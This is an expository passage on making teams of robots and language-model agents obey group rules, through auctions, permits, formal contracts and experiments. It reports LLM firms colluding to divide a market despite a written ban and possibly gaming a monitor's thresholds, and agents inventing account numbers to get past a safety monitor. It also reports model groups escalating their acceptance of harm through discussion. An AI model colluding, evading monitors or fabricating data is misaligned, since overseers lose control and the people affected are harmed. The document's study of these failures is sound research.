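A designer can add rules that link tasks. Whitten and colleagues developed a *coupled-constraint* version of the bundle algorithm for missions where rules of engagement connect one task to another. Before the auction, the designer sorts the tasks into groups so that the only rule linking tasks in different groups is the ban on duplicates. For each pair of tasks within a group, a table records whether one requires the other, they exclude each other, or they are unrelated. Another code covers tasks that need either of two others, and a second table holds timing rules.

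The robots bid differently depending on whether a requirement is one-way or mutual. If a robot may inspect the damage only after another has attacked a target, it cannot bid on the inspection until some robot has claimed the attack. Whitten and colleagues call this *pessimistic* bidding. It would fail for the dialysis machine, whose parts are useless separately, because each robot would wait for the others to bid first. For such tasks the robots bid *optimistically*. One claims a part and waits a set number of rounds for partners. If none come forward, it releases the part, and after a few failed attempts it stops bidding first.

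Whitten and colleagues tested this on a simulated mission with sixteen drones. Attacking a target required one drone to strike it and another to measure its position, and the two had to arrive within twenty seconds of each other. The plain algorithm assigned about as many tasks as the new version, but a growing share of them could not go ahead because some requirement was unmet. Every task the new version assigned met its requirements. The new version also sent more messages, and their number grew roughly in line with the number of tasks, while under the plain algorithm it stayed about constant.

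A table of pairs can easily encode "not both A and B", but that is stricter than the ward's rule, which involves three exits at once. To get round this with the either-or code, the hospital could add three jobs called "keep A clear", "keep B clear" and "keep C clear", each of which excludes parking at that exit. Parking at A would then require some robot to hold "keep B clear" or "keep C clear", and likewise for the other exits. If equipment stood at all three, no robot could hold any of the new jobs, so none of the parking jobs would meet its requirement. The new jobs also need a suitable value. If it is too low, bids for the parking jobs beat bids for all three new jobs, and the robots must then release the parking jobs.

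All this works only for rules written down in advance. The table would not help if nobody had noticed that a bed at B also blocks the way to C. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) gives an example of this problem from disaster relief, where a search robot may discover only on arrival that it needs another robot to clear debris. In the paper's auction, a bid measures how much a task would add to the whole team's expected score, including the value of having a robot near a place where it may be needed. In simulations, this raised the expected value of a mission by up to 15% compared with sending extra robots as a precaution.

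Such bids can enforce a limit on what the robots do together. If the team loses 100 points when every exit is full, the hoist's bid falls from 6 to −94 once other robots have claimed A and B. But the auctioneer must accept one bid at a time. While all the exits are empty, none of the three jobs would incur the penalty by itself, but accepting all three bids at once would leave the team with 25 − 100 = −75. Rossano and colleagues accept only the highest bid in each round for a similar reason, since bids that are good separately can reduce the team's score when combined. Their method needs a central auctioneer, so it lacks some of the independence that makes the bundle algorithm attractive.

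To obey cumulative limits, the robots need a running total. In *Consensus-Based Dynamic Task Allocation for Multi-Robot System Considering Payloads Consumption* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), each robot keeps a table of the supplies that every robot has committed to every task, and the robots exchange these tables along with their claims. The same method could track disturbances to patients, but the tables can be out of date, so the robots would still have to reserve their trips.

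### Selection by optimism

So far the robots have had correct figures for the harm each task does. Usually they have to estimate it, and an auction then tends to pick a robot whose estimate is too low.

Suppose a rule forbids any task whose expected harm exceeds 10 units. One task's true harm is 10.5, so no robot should do it. Each robot's estimate of the harm has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A robot that follows the rule takes the task if its estimate is 10 or less, which happens 31% of the time. If five robots consider the task and any of them may take it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%.

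| Robots that may take the task | Chance that at least one does | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 10.5 |
| 2 | 52% | 9.9 |
| 3 | 67% | 9.7 |
| 5 | 84% | 9.3 |
| 10 | 98% | 9.0 |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several agents can act without the others' consent and each acts on its own judgment of whether the act does more good than harm. If each agent independently has probability p of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as N grows. This can happen even if no agent is selfish or biased towards action. Their example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many others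 could have brought rabbits, but one person who underestimated the harm was enough to start a plague.

They compare the curse to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the goods' value. A task auction can combine the two. If each robot bids the task's benefit minus its own estimate of the harm, and the benefit is the same for all, the robot with the lowest estimate wins. With five bidders, the lowest estimate averages 9.3. A hospital that recorded only the winners' estimates would therefore find an average below its limit, although the true harm was above it.

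The chance that at least one of the five robots accepts the task is still 84% if a nurse offers it to them one at a time until one accepts, instead of having them compete all at once. A refusal protects the patient only if the other robots must then refuse too.

### Requiring several approvals

One remedy is to require more than one robot to approve the task. This requirement also affects tasks that should go ahead, such as one with a true harm of 9.5.

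| Approvals needed from five robots | Task with harm 10.5 goes ahead | Task with harm 9.5 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 49% | 97% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 3% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 16% |

A majority of three accepts harmful tasks as often as it blocks acceptable ones. Requiring all five approvals nearly always stops harmful tasks, but it also stops most acceptable ones, because a single pessimist can block them. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. If harming a patient is much worse than missing a delivery, requiring four approvals may still be sensible.

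If the robots can share their estimates, averaging them is slightly better than a majority vote. The average lets the harmful task through 13% of the time and the acceptable one 87% of the time. If one robot, chosen in advance, decides alone, those rates are 31% and 69%, regardless of the team's size.

Robots that cannot communicate can each apply a stricter limit. In the example, if all five lower their limit from 10 to about 9.03, the chance that any of them takes the harmful task falls back to 31%. Bostrom and colleagues derive such adjustments by having each agent estimate the act's value on the assumption that its own initial estimate is the most favourable. In a model where an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and errors in the estimates vary as much as the initiatives' true values, an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents and above 1 if there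 are four. The agents therefore need to know roughly how many others could act.

These figures assume independent errors, but copies of one model may make the same mistake. If the five robots' errors are identical, the harmful task goes ahead 31% of the time, whether it needs one approval or five. If half of the variance in each error comes from a shared cause, the chance is 65% when the task needs one approval and 27% when it needs three. Shared errors make it less dangerous to let any single robot approve a task, but they also make additional approvals less useful. Bostrom and colleagues likewise say that majority voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. A hospital that requires five approvals should get some of them from robots with different sensors or different models.

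Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that dissenters have often done good by acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had needed a majority of those with access to agree. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past institutions may, for other reasons, have discouraged independent action too much. The objection is weaker for a hospital robot, which can report its disagreement to a nurse instead of acting on it.

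### A price on harm or a stock of permits

A hospital could charge for the harm a task does instead of banning tasks above some level of harm. Each robot would pay a fee for every trip past the beds, from a budget its department provides, and would make the trip only if the delivery is worth more than the fee.

Suppose the limit is again ten trips a night. Robot 1 has six deliveries worth 9 each, robot 2 has four worth 5 each, and robot 3 has five worth 3 each. A fee of 4 per delivery deters robot 3 and leaves ten trips. The next night, robot 3's deliveries are worth 6 each, so all three robots pay the fee for every delivery, and the patients hear fifteen trips.

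Each robot has obeyed its rule, which was to pay for its trips. The fee keeps the total to ten only if the hospital knows what the deliveries are worth, and it fails on busy nights, when the limit matters most. A fee also cannot preserve a prohibition. If entering the isolation room costs 40 units, a robot with a delivery worth 50 will enter. The hospital could set the fee higher than any robot's budget, but that would amount to a ban.

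With tradable permits, the hospital fixes the number of trips and the robots settle the price. It issues ten permits a night, each good for one trip, and the robots can buy and sell them. On the second night, the permits go to the ten most valuable deliveries, which are all six of robot 1's and four of robot 3's. The total stays at ten no matter what the deliveries are worth or how much the robots bid. The permits preserve the cumulative limit, provided that no robot can travel without one and that louder machines need more permits per trip. They also avoid the main fault of fixed allowances, because a robot can sell permits it doesn't need.

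The total does not show who bears the harm. Suppose the ward has an east bay and a west bay, and the hospital gives five permits to the robots serving each bay. If deliveries to the west bay are worth more, the west bay's robots will buy all the east bay robots' permits, and patients in the west bay will hear ten trips while those in the east bay hear none. Every sale leaves both the buyer and the seller better off, but the patients are not parties to it. If the hospital also has a rule that patients in either bay may hear no more than six trips, these sales break it even though the total is still ten.

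The hospital could prevent this by requiring a second permit specific to the bay and issuing only six per bay. The robots could still make ten trips in all, but no more than six past the same patients. Finer divisions protect smaller groups but leave fewer useful trades. If each bed had its own permits, robots could trade only with others that visit the same patient, and the scheme would have little advantage over fixed allowances.

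### Language models dividing a market

Markets can also go wrong if the bidders coordinate. For example, robots in a permit market might each take over one bay and stop bidding against one another. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how readily language models divide a market and whether a written ban stops them.

In each run, language models played two firms that sold the same two goods. Every round, each firm chose how much of each good to make, and the price of a good fell as the firms' combined output rose. The firms saw past outputs, prices and profits, and kept their own notes, but they could not send each other messages. The set-up follows an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which each firm could make one good more cheaply than its rival. In all ten runs reported for that setting, the firms divided the market, and each often settled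 at around 80 units of the good it made more cheaply and 5 of the other.

Making a lot of one good breaks no rule, and a firm that can make it cheaply has a legitimate reason to do so. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore compare each result with the *Cournot–Nash equilibrium*, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. In Lin and colleagues' market, the price was 100 minus half the total output, and the firms' costs were 40 and 50 per unit. At equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. An 80–5 split is more than three times as uneven, which counts as severe on Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' scale of 0 to 4. The scale also accounts for how far one firm dominates each good.

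The experiment tested three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms were free to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and dividing the market, but attached no penalty. In the third, a program monitored their outputs and punished signs of market division.

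| Condition | Runs with severe market division | Average score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban did not reliably lower scores. The average score of the Grok-4 Fast pair fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but that of the GPT-5 Mini pair rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The penalties lowered the scores of all six pairs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents pursuing profit. The form of the rule may also have made it less effective, because market division depends on both firms' outputs, while the rule requires each firm to choose independently. A firm that never communicates with its rival could believe that it is complying.

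The monitoring program began with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with suspension from the market as a last resort. Firms could recover their good standing by competing again. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. A penalty deters a firm if the chance of detection times the size of the penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If colluding earns an extra 100 per round and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 400. If the fine is smaller, the firm still profits on average from colluding, so it will pay the fine and carry on.

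Two features of the design make it less certain that the penalties worked. The program punished firms for specialising and for dominating a good, and the experiment measured collusion by the same two signs. The firms may therefore have learned to stay below the program's thresholds without competing any harder, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing a market also need not raise prices. With an 80–5 split in Lin and colleagues' market, the firms would produce so much that each good would sell for 57.5, less than the equilibrium price of about 63.3 under ordinary competition. Profits were lower under the penalties, but the fines would account for some of the fall.

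### Do markets weaken moral restraint?

A market might also make its participants more willing to cause harm, so that they stop obeying their rules. Economists disagreed about this long before they could test it. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* recounts that Adam Smith expected markets to civilise people, while Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected markets to bring out the worst in them.

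In a well-known experiment published in 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people a choice between saving a mouse's life and receiving money. When people decided alone, 45.9% were willing to let the mouse die for €10. In some other groups, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split a sum that they would receive only if the mouse died. In others, several buyers and sellers traded with one another. In this larger market, 75.9% were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less, and the price of a mouse's life fell steeply as trading went on. For goods with no moral significance, the differences between deciding alone and trading were small.

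The falling price is weak evidence that anyone's values changed. In a market with several sellers, the trade goes to whoever will accept the least, so the price reflects the least reluctant sellers. If 45.9% of people would accept €10 when alone, there is a 95% chance that at least one of five people chosen at random would. This is the same kind of selection that picks the most optimistic robot. Selection does not explain the rise from 45.9% to 75.9%, because those figures are shares of all the participants.

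Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reproduced the original experiment's main difference between people who decided alone and people in a market. In the original, those who decided alone chose only once, while those in the market had repeated chances to trade. Additional treatments traced the difference to this repetition rather than to the market. Neither experiment tested AI agents, but if they responded to repetition as these people did, a robot that refused a harmful task when first asked might accept it after several nights of auctions, and a test with a single offer would not reveal this.

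## Proving that the combined system obeys the rule

Unlike a trial, a proof can cover everything a team of robots might do, but the number of cases makes this difficult. If each robot can be in ten states, such as charging or carrying a bed to exit A, three robots have 1,000 joint states and ten have ten billion. *Compositional verification* avoids checking them one by one. Engineers prove a property of each part separately, then deduce the property they want for the whole.

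### Traces, invariants and contracts

A *trace* is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. On the ward, a trace might begin with every exit clear, continue with a bed at A, and end with a bed at A and a trolley at B. The exit rule requires that no state in any trace has all three exits blocked. This makes it a *safety property*, a rule that something bad never happens. Any trace that breaks such a rule does so at a particular step, and no later step can undo the violation. "Every patient eventually gets their medicine" is not a safety property, because a patient who is still waiting may get it later.

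To prove a safety property, engineers usually look for an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. Such a statement is true at every point in every trace. "At least one exit is clear" is true at the start, but it is not an invariant if a robot may move a bed to the last clear exit. The invariant must also state what prevents robots from doing that.

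An *assume-guarantee contract* specifies what a component must do as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and it guarantees that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a false authorisation and the agent pays too much, the agent has not broken its contract. Formally, a component fulfils a contract if each of its traces either breaks the assumption or satisfies the guarantee.

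The basic proof rule combines two components:

1. The first component guarantees G whenever its surroundings satisfy A.
2. The second component guarantees A, whatever its surroundings do.
3. Therefore the two components running together guarantee G.

Engineers can check each of the first two statements by examining one component, so they never have to list the joint states.

### Two tokens for three exits

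An obvious contract for the ward, "each robot blocks at most two exits", does not imply the group rule, since robot 1 may block A and B while robot 2 blocks C. All three robots kept to this contract in the ward vote. Adding up the three limits shows only that the robots block at most six exits, and the ward has only three.

Suppose instead that the hospital puts two tokens on a rack. Under the new contract, a robot blocks an exit only while it holds a token for that exit, and it keeps the token until the exit is clear again. Let r be the number of tokens on the rack, tᵢ the number that robot i holds, and bᵢ the number of exits that robot i is blocking. The invariant has two parts:

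- bᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every robot i
- r + t₁ + t₂ + t₃ = 2

At the start, every exit is clear and both tokens are on the rack, so both parts are true. Four kinds of step can change the numbers.

| Step by robot i | Change | Why the invariant stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a token | r falls by 1, tᵢ rises by 1 | The total is unchanged, and the robot has more tokens than before |
| Blocks an exit | bᵢ rises by 1 | The contract allows this only if bᵢ was below tᵢ |
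| Clears an exit | bᵢ falls by 1 | The robot needs fewer tokens than before |
| Returns a token | tᵢ falls by 1, r rises by 1 | The total is unchanged, and the contract allows this only if bᵢ was below tᵢ |

Adding the first part of the invariant over the three robots, and then using the second part, gives

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≤ 2.

The robots therefore never block more than two exits, and at least one of the three stays clear.

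The proof does not depend on how the robots decide or how many there are. They can hold the same vote as before and resolve to block all three exits, but they cannot carry out the decision because there is no third token. Adding robots to the team only adds more inequalities of the same kind, one for each robot. The tokens cap the total without fixing each robot's share, as tradable permits do for trips.

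The first contract failed because it applied the group's limit to each robot. The second works because its author started from the group rule and looked for local conditions that together imply it. Usually several sets of conditions will do. "No robot ever blocks A" also implies the exit rule, and so does "robots 1 and 2 may each block one exit, and robot 3 none". Neither needs a rack, but the first of these permanently gives up the storage space at A, and the second leaves robot 3 with nowhere to put its hoist even when the other two have nothing to store.

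The proof is only as good as its assumptions about the ward:

- *Nobody can copy a token.* If the tokens are entries in a database, the rack has to deal with one request at a time, like the shared account for trips.
- *The contract covers everyone who can block an exit.* A porter with a trolley, or a cleaning robot from another company, can block the third exit without a token.
- *Each token stands for one exit.* If a bed at B also blocks the way to C, one token is enough to block two exits.
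- *Tokens come back only when exits are clear.* If a robot breaks down, the hospital may want to reissue its token after an hour, but the robot's bed may still be in the doorway.

Language-model agents can use the same accounting for money and computing time. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a team of four agents in which two kept asking each other for clarification, unnoticed, for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Ye and Tan propose a conservation law, under which the budgets an agent gives its subagents may not add up to more than its own. In their delegation tests, no team broke this law. Spending is harder to control than tokens on a rack, because the cost of a request to a language model is known only after the model has answered. A strict guarantee would require the system to reserve the highest possible cost before each request.

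### Promises that depend on each other

The robots depend on the rack to keep only two tokens in circulation, and the rack depends on the robots not to return forged ones. The basic proof rule does not cover this case, because it requires one component to meet its guarantee whatever the other does.

Simply letting each component assume the other's promise does not prove that the combined system obeys the rule. Suppose robot 1 promises to keep exit A clear if robot 2 keeps exit B clear, and robot 2 promises to keep B clear if robot 1 keeps A clear. If both robots block their exits, neither has broken its contract, because the condition of each promise is false.

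The problem goes away if each robot's promise about the next step depends only on what has happened so far. Suppose robot 1 promises that if exit B has been clear up to now, exit A will stay clear through the next step, and robot 2 promises the same with A and B exchanged. Both exits are clear at the start, so both are clear after one step, then after two, and so on. This works for safety properties but not for promises that something will eventually happen. If each robot promises to clear its exit once the other has cleared its own, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

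Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid circular reasoning by checking all the agents' promises together. In their smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent had to be safe whatever the other did, both would have to choose 0, even if the team does best with (1, 0). If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

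Their program accepts a set of promises if the promises together imply the group rule and the agents can keep them. To test the second condition, it starts with all the states in which nobody has broken a promise. It keeps a state only if it can give each agent a list of permitted actions such that every combination of choices from those lists leads to a remaining state. It repeats this check until it has no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, staying within the remaining states is an invariant of the system. The agents can then choose freely from their own lists without consulting one another, as long as each can work out its current list from what it observes.

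Adalat and colleagues tested the method on agents that learn by trial and error in six simulated environments. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner may enter only because the contracts commit the others to staying on their plates. In three of the six environments, no set of independent permissions could enforce the chosen safety rule. Where independent permissions did work, the contracts earned the team more reward than the permissions did, approaching that of a central controller.

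### Spera's theorem on pooled capabilities

Contracts of this kind describe what agents do with abilities the designer already knows about. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) studies agents that gain a new ability by working together.

A *capability* in this model is anything an agent can do or has access to. A *hypergraph* records which capabilities lead to others. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, an arrow in a hypergraph may start from several capabilities, and here the agent can follow it only if it has all of them. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything an agent can reach from that set by following arrows until it gains nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

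Spera's counterexample needs only three capabilities. On the ward, these could be having the keycard for the drug cabinet, knowing its PIN, and opening the cabinet, which robots are forbidden to do. The only arrow leads from the keycard and the PIN together to the open cabinet. A robot with just the keycard is safe, and so is a robot that knows just the PIN, but together they can open the cabinet. Spera calls safety non-compositional because two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one. This could not happen if every arrow started from a single capability, because the team could reach only what some member could already reach alone.

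Spera says that the mathematics is not new. Researchers had already found the same pattern in logic programming and in Petri nets, which are models of processes that run side by side, and security specialists have for decades studied attacks that combine privileges. Spera claims only that applying the mathematics to AI agents is new. The theorem is compatible with the token proof. It shows that the whole is not necessarily safe just because every part is, while the token proof uses stronger facts about the parts and the rack they share. Spera's model also does not cover the tokens, because its agents never lose a capability once they have it.

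The theorem concerns what agents can do together, not how they vote. A team has the keycard if any member has it, so pooling capabilities is like a vote in which one yes is enough. The rule "Do not have both the keycard and the PIN" is a clause of size two. Majority voting preserves it, but pooling breaks it when one robot has the keycard and another has the PIN. A hospital that has checked its rules for majority voting must check them again if its robots share equipment or passwords.

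Under Spera's *coalition criterion*, a team of agents that are each safe alone is unsafe if and only if its pooled capabilities include a minimally unsafe set. A set is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed, as with the keycard and the PIN. The hospital could list these sets once and compare every new team with the list, although their number can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. To check a single team, it can instead compute the closure of the team's pooled capabilities, which takes time proportional to the size of the hypergraph.

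Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large systems. This cannot be right unless P equals NP, because a program can decide it quickly by computing the closure of the set and of each version with one capability missing.

Spera measured how common such joint dependencies are in 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of the sequences, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities at once (47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second). Most joint dependencies are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary. In the first benchmark, an automated rule identified the dependencies and people checked only a tenth of the sequences, so the figure may change when Spera repeats the study on two further benchmarks. Still, if joint dependencies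 are nearly this common, an audit that follows one capability at a time will miss much of what a team can do.

### Rules that compare several runs

A single run is enough to tell whether the robots have kept the exit rule. Now suppose the hospital forbids its robots to serve privately insured patients better than others. A run in which a patient waits fifteen minutes neither keeps nor breaks this rule, because the rule depends on how long the patient would have waited with different insurance, which is a different run. In 2008 the computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such rules *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty permits or forbids whole *sets* of traces, rather than individual traces as a safety property does.

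Ordinary contracts constrain each run separately, so they cannot express a rule against discrimination. Suppose a contract requires a robot to answer every call within five to fifteen minutes. A robot that always takes five minutes for private patients and fifteen for the rest discriminates in every run without breaking the contract. The contract allows any behavior within its limits, and a robot can discriminate without going outside them.

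Robots that are fair separately can also be unfair together. Suppose the ward's schedule assigns each patient heads or tails at random. Robot 1 visits the patients with heads, while Robot 2 visits publicly insured patients with heads and privately insured patients with tails. Each robot visits half of the patients in each group, so an inspector who compares visit rates finds nothing wrong with either.

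| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Privately insured | one visit, from robot 1 | one visit, from robot 2 |
| Publicly insured | two visits | no visit |

Every private patient gets a visit, and half of the public patients get none.

If a rule compares only two runs at a time, engineers can turn it into an ordinary safety property. They analyse two copies of the whole system side by side, with the same patients and requests but different insurance, and look for an invariant that guarantees equal waiting times. Pairing the copies turns a system with 1,000 states into one with a million. The method does not work for a rule about averages, such as equal mean waiting times over a year, because no fixed number of runs is enough to show a violation.

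### When each contract holds 99% of the time

The token proof assumes that every robot always keeps its contract. For an agent built on a language model, engineers can usually show only that it does so with some probability. If each of twenty agents independently keeps its contract on 99% of nights, all twenty do so on about 82% of nights (0.99²⁰).

The agents may not be independent, in which case the probability can be higher or lower. It is highest, at 99%, if all the agents fail on the same nights. It is lowest if no two agents ever fail on the same night, since each agent then fails on a different 1% of nights.

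| Agents, each 99% reliable | All comply, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 99% |

For twenty agents, dropping the independence assumption lowers the guaranteed probability by only two percentage points. The group may still keep its rule on some nights when an agent breaks its contract. For example, a robot that parks a bed at A without a token does no harm if B and C are clear.

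*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning inside a single agent. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies, the next checks whether conditions in the building allow the plan, and the third controls the robot's movements. Each layer assumes what the previous one guarantees. If each layer is 99% reliable, all three work at least 97% of the time. The exact figure is the first layer's reliability, multiplied by the second's when the first has worked, and by the third's when both have. Engineers have to measure those conditional reliabilities again whenever somebody updates the model.

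Bensalem and colleagues point out that if one language model runs several layers, the layers will tend to fail together, so assuming that they fail independently makes the system look less safe than it is. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, warn that shared failures make a system look safer than it is. Both are right, because they consider different systems. In the system Bensalem and colleagues consider, one failure is enough to cause harm, so harm is less likely if failures coincide. In the other, a spare agent or a reviewer is supposed to make up for another's failure, and it cannot do that if it fails at the same time.

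Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often this happens in an experiment with 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. For example, if each agent failed on 10% of missions independently, both would fail on 1%. With this much overlap, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the second agent would add almost no protection. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from another company did not reduce it significantly further.

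If we don't assume that agents fail independently, the guaranteed minimum reliability of the combined system is often useless. It is zero for twenty agents whose average reliability is 95% or less. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise it by measuring how often the agents comply together, then computing the worst case consistent with those measurements. For one four-stage system, using fourteen measured quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%. Few hospitals would accept a guarantee that low. Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence between agents may give a higher figure, but if the model is wrong, collecting more data won't correct the error and will make engineers more confident in the result.

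### Contracts for language-model agents

The best results so far are for single agents. Xiao and colleagues turn written procedures into contracts about an agent's tool calls, such as "issue no refund before approval". A small program outside the language model checks each proposed call and blocks any that would break a contract. They tested this method on customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank and a library.

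| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker language model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. The program that enforces the contracts does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But it can check only what appears in the tool calls, so it will not detect a cruel message sent through a permitted tool.

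Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, go further and require a proof for every call. In their example, a family hires an agent to arrange a trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Before each call, a program named the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, and it makes the call only if the agent's proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even if finding it is hard, so the family can trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tool descriptions instead of the agent. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, provided that the agent cannot get round the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues base that part of the argument on non-interference, the condition that what one process does makes no difference to another. This is itself a hyperproperty,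 so checking calls one at a time cannot establish it.

Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for "one agent under one contract". If the family hired two agents under separate contracts of this kind, each could commit €2,000, and both would have proved every step. The family would need one budget that both agents draw on, for the same reason that the ward needs one rack. But Ciliberto and colleagues explain how to combine separately verified tools. For instance, a booking tool may run alongside a payment tool only if the payment tool's description allows for charges from earlier payments that arrive during the booking.

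Researchers have shown much less about systems of several language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for such agents. Only two verified systems of several agents, and both treated the team as a single machine. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems that the review compares, only one covers teams, and only partly. Xiao and colleagues count other agents as part of an agent's surroundings and leave combining contracts to future work. Bensalem and colleagues limit their method to one agent because none of its layers checks the messages that agents send each other. Ye and Tan's budgets cover teams, but they limit spending rather than harm.

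Blocking bad steps also does not ensure that agents finish their tasks. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They kept trying other unsafe workarounds, such as inventing account numbers. The agents in Xiao and colleagues' tests did far better, perhaps because the program showed them which step they had missed, but the tasks and models also differed.

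Verification becomes harder as the number of agents grows. For a single agent, the time needed to check a fixed rule grows at worst as a power of the size of the model that describes it. For several agents running at once, Dantas and colleagues report that the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the agents' separate descriptions, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time. Determining what a group of agents could bring about by choosing their actions cleverly is harder still. No algorithm can answer this question in every case if the agents remember everything they have observed but cannot see one another's internal states. Language-model agents usually work under roughly these conditions.

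These results describe the worst case for arbitrary teams. The token proof is the same length for three robots as for three hundred, because the designer chose a contract that makes the group rule easy to prove. Designing a team with a proof in mind therefore takes much less work than finding a proof for an existing team.

Someone still has to translate the rule correctly into a formal language. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, nearly all of the language models' translations from ordinary English into a formal planning language were grammatical, but only 25–34% had the right meaning. If a hospital asked a model to formalise "the robots must leave one exit clear", the model might return "each robot blocks at most two exits". The hospital could then correctly prove that every robot obeys this second rule, even though the robots might still block every exit between them.

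## What experiments with groups of language models found

Unlike the agents discussed so far, language models usually talk before the group decides, and the conversation can change what they consider acceptable. Many also work in teams that never vote, because a manager splits the job into parts and each agent completes one. In experiments on both arrangements in 2025 and 2026, groups often accepted more harm than a single copy of the same model did, though not with every model or task.

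### Discussion changes the agents' judgments

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) compared how six language models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups. Alone, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, and then each copy rated the act privately. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ.

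In *personal* dilemmas, someone must directly harm one person to help several others, for example by pushing a man to his death to save five. All six models rated such harm as more acceptable when they were in groups than when they were alone, although GPT-4.1's ratings changed significantly only in groups of three. In *impersonal* dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch, the ratings did not change significantly.

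In personal dilemmas, working in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 on average. For instance, if a model working alone had a 30% chance of rating an act above 4, a group member would have a 44% chance. For Gemma 3, which shifted the most, the chance would be 69%. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

In one of the published discussions, the agents' ratings climbed although the facts of the case stayed the same. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor tells a parent to choose one of two children for a fatal experiment, or he will take both. The first agent initially rated choosing a child at 2, and the second agent rated it at 3. Their next ratings were 4 and 5, and after six rounds both gave it a 6. The first agent then raised its rating to 7 in its private reflection. Most of the later contributions repeated earlier arguments,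 and each agent praised the other's reasoning before confirming or raising its own score.

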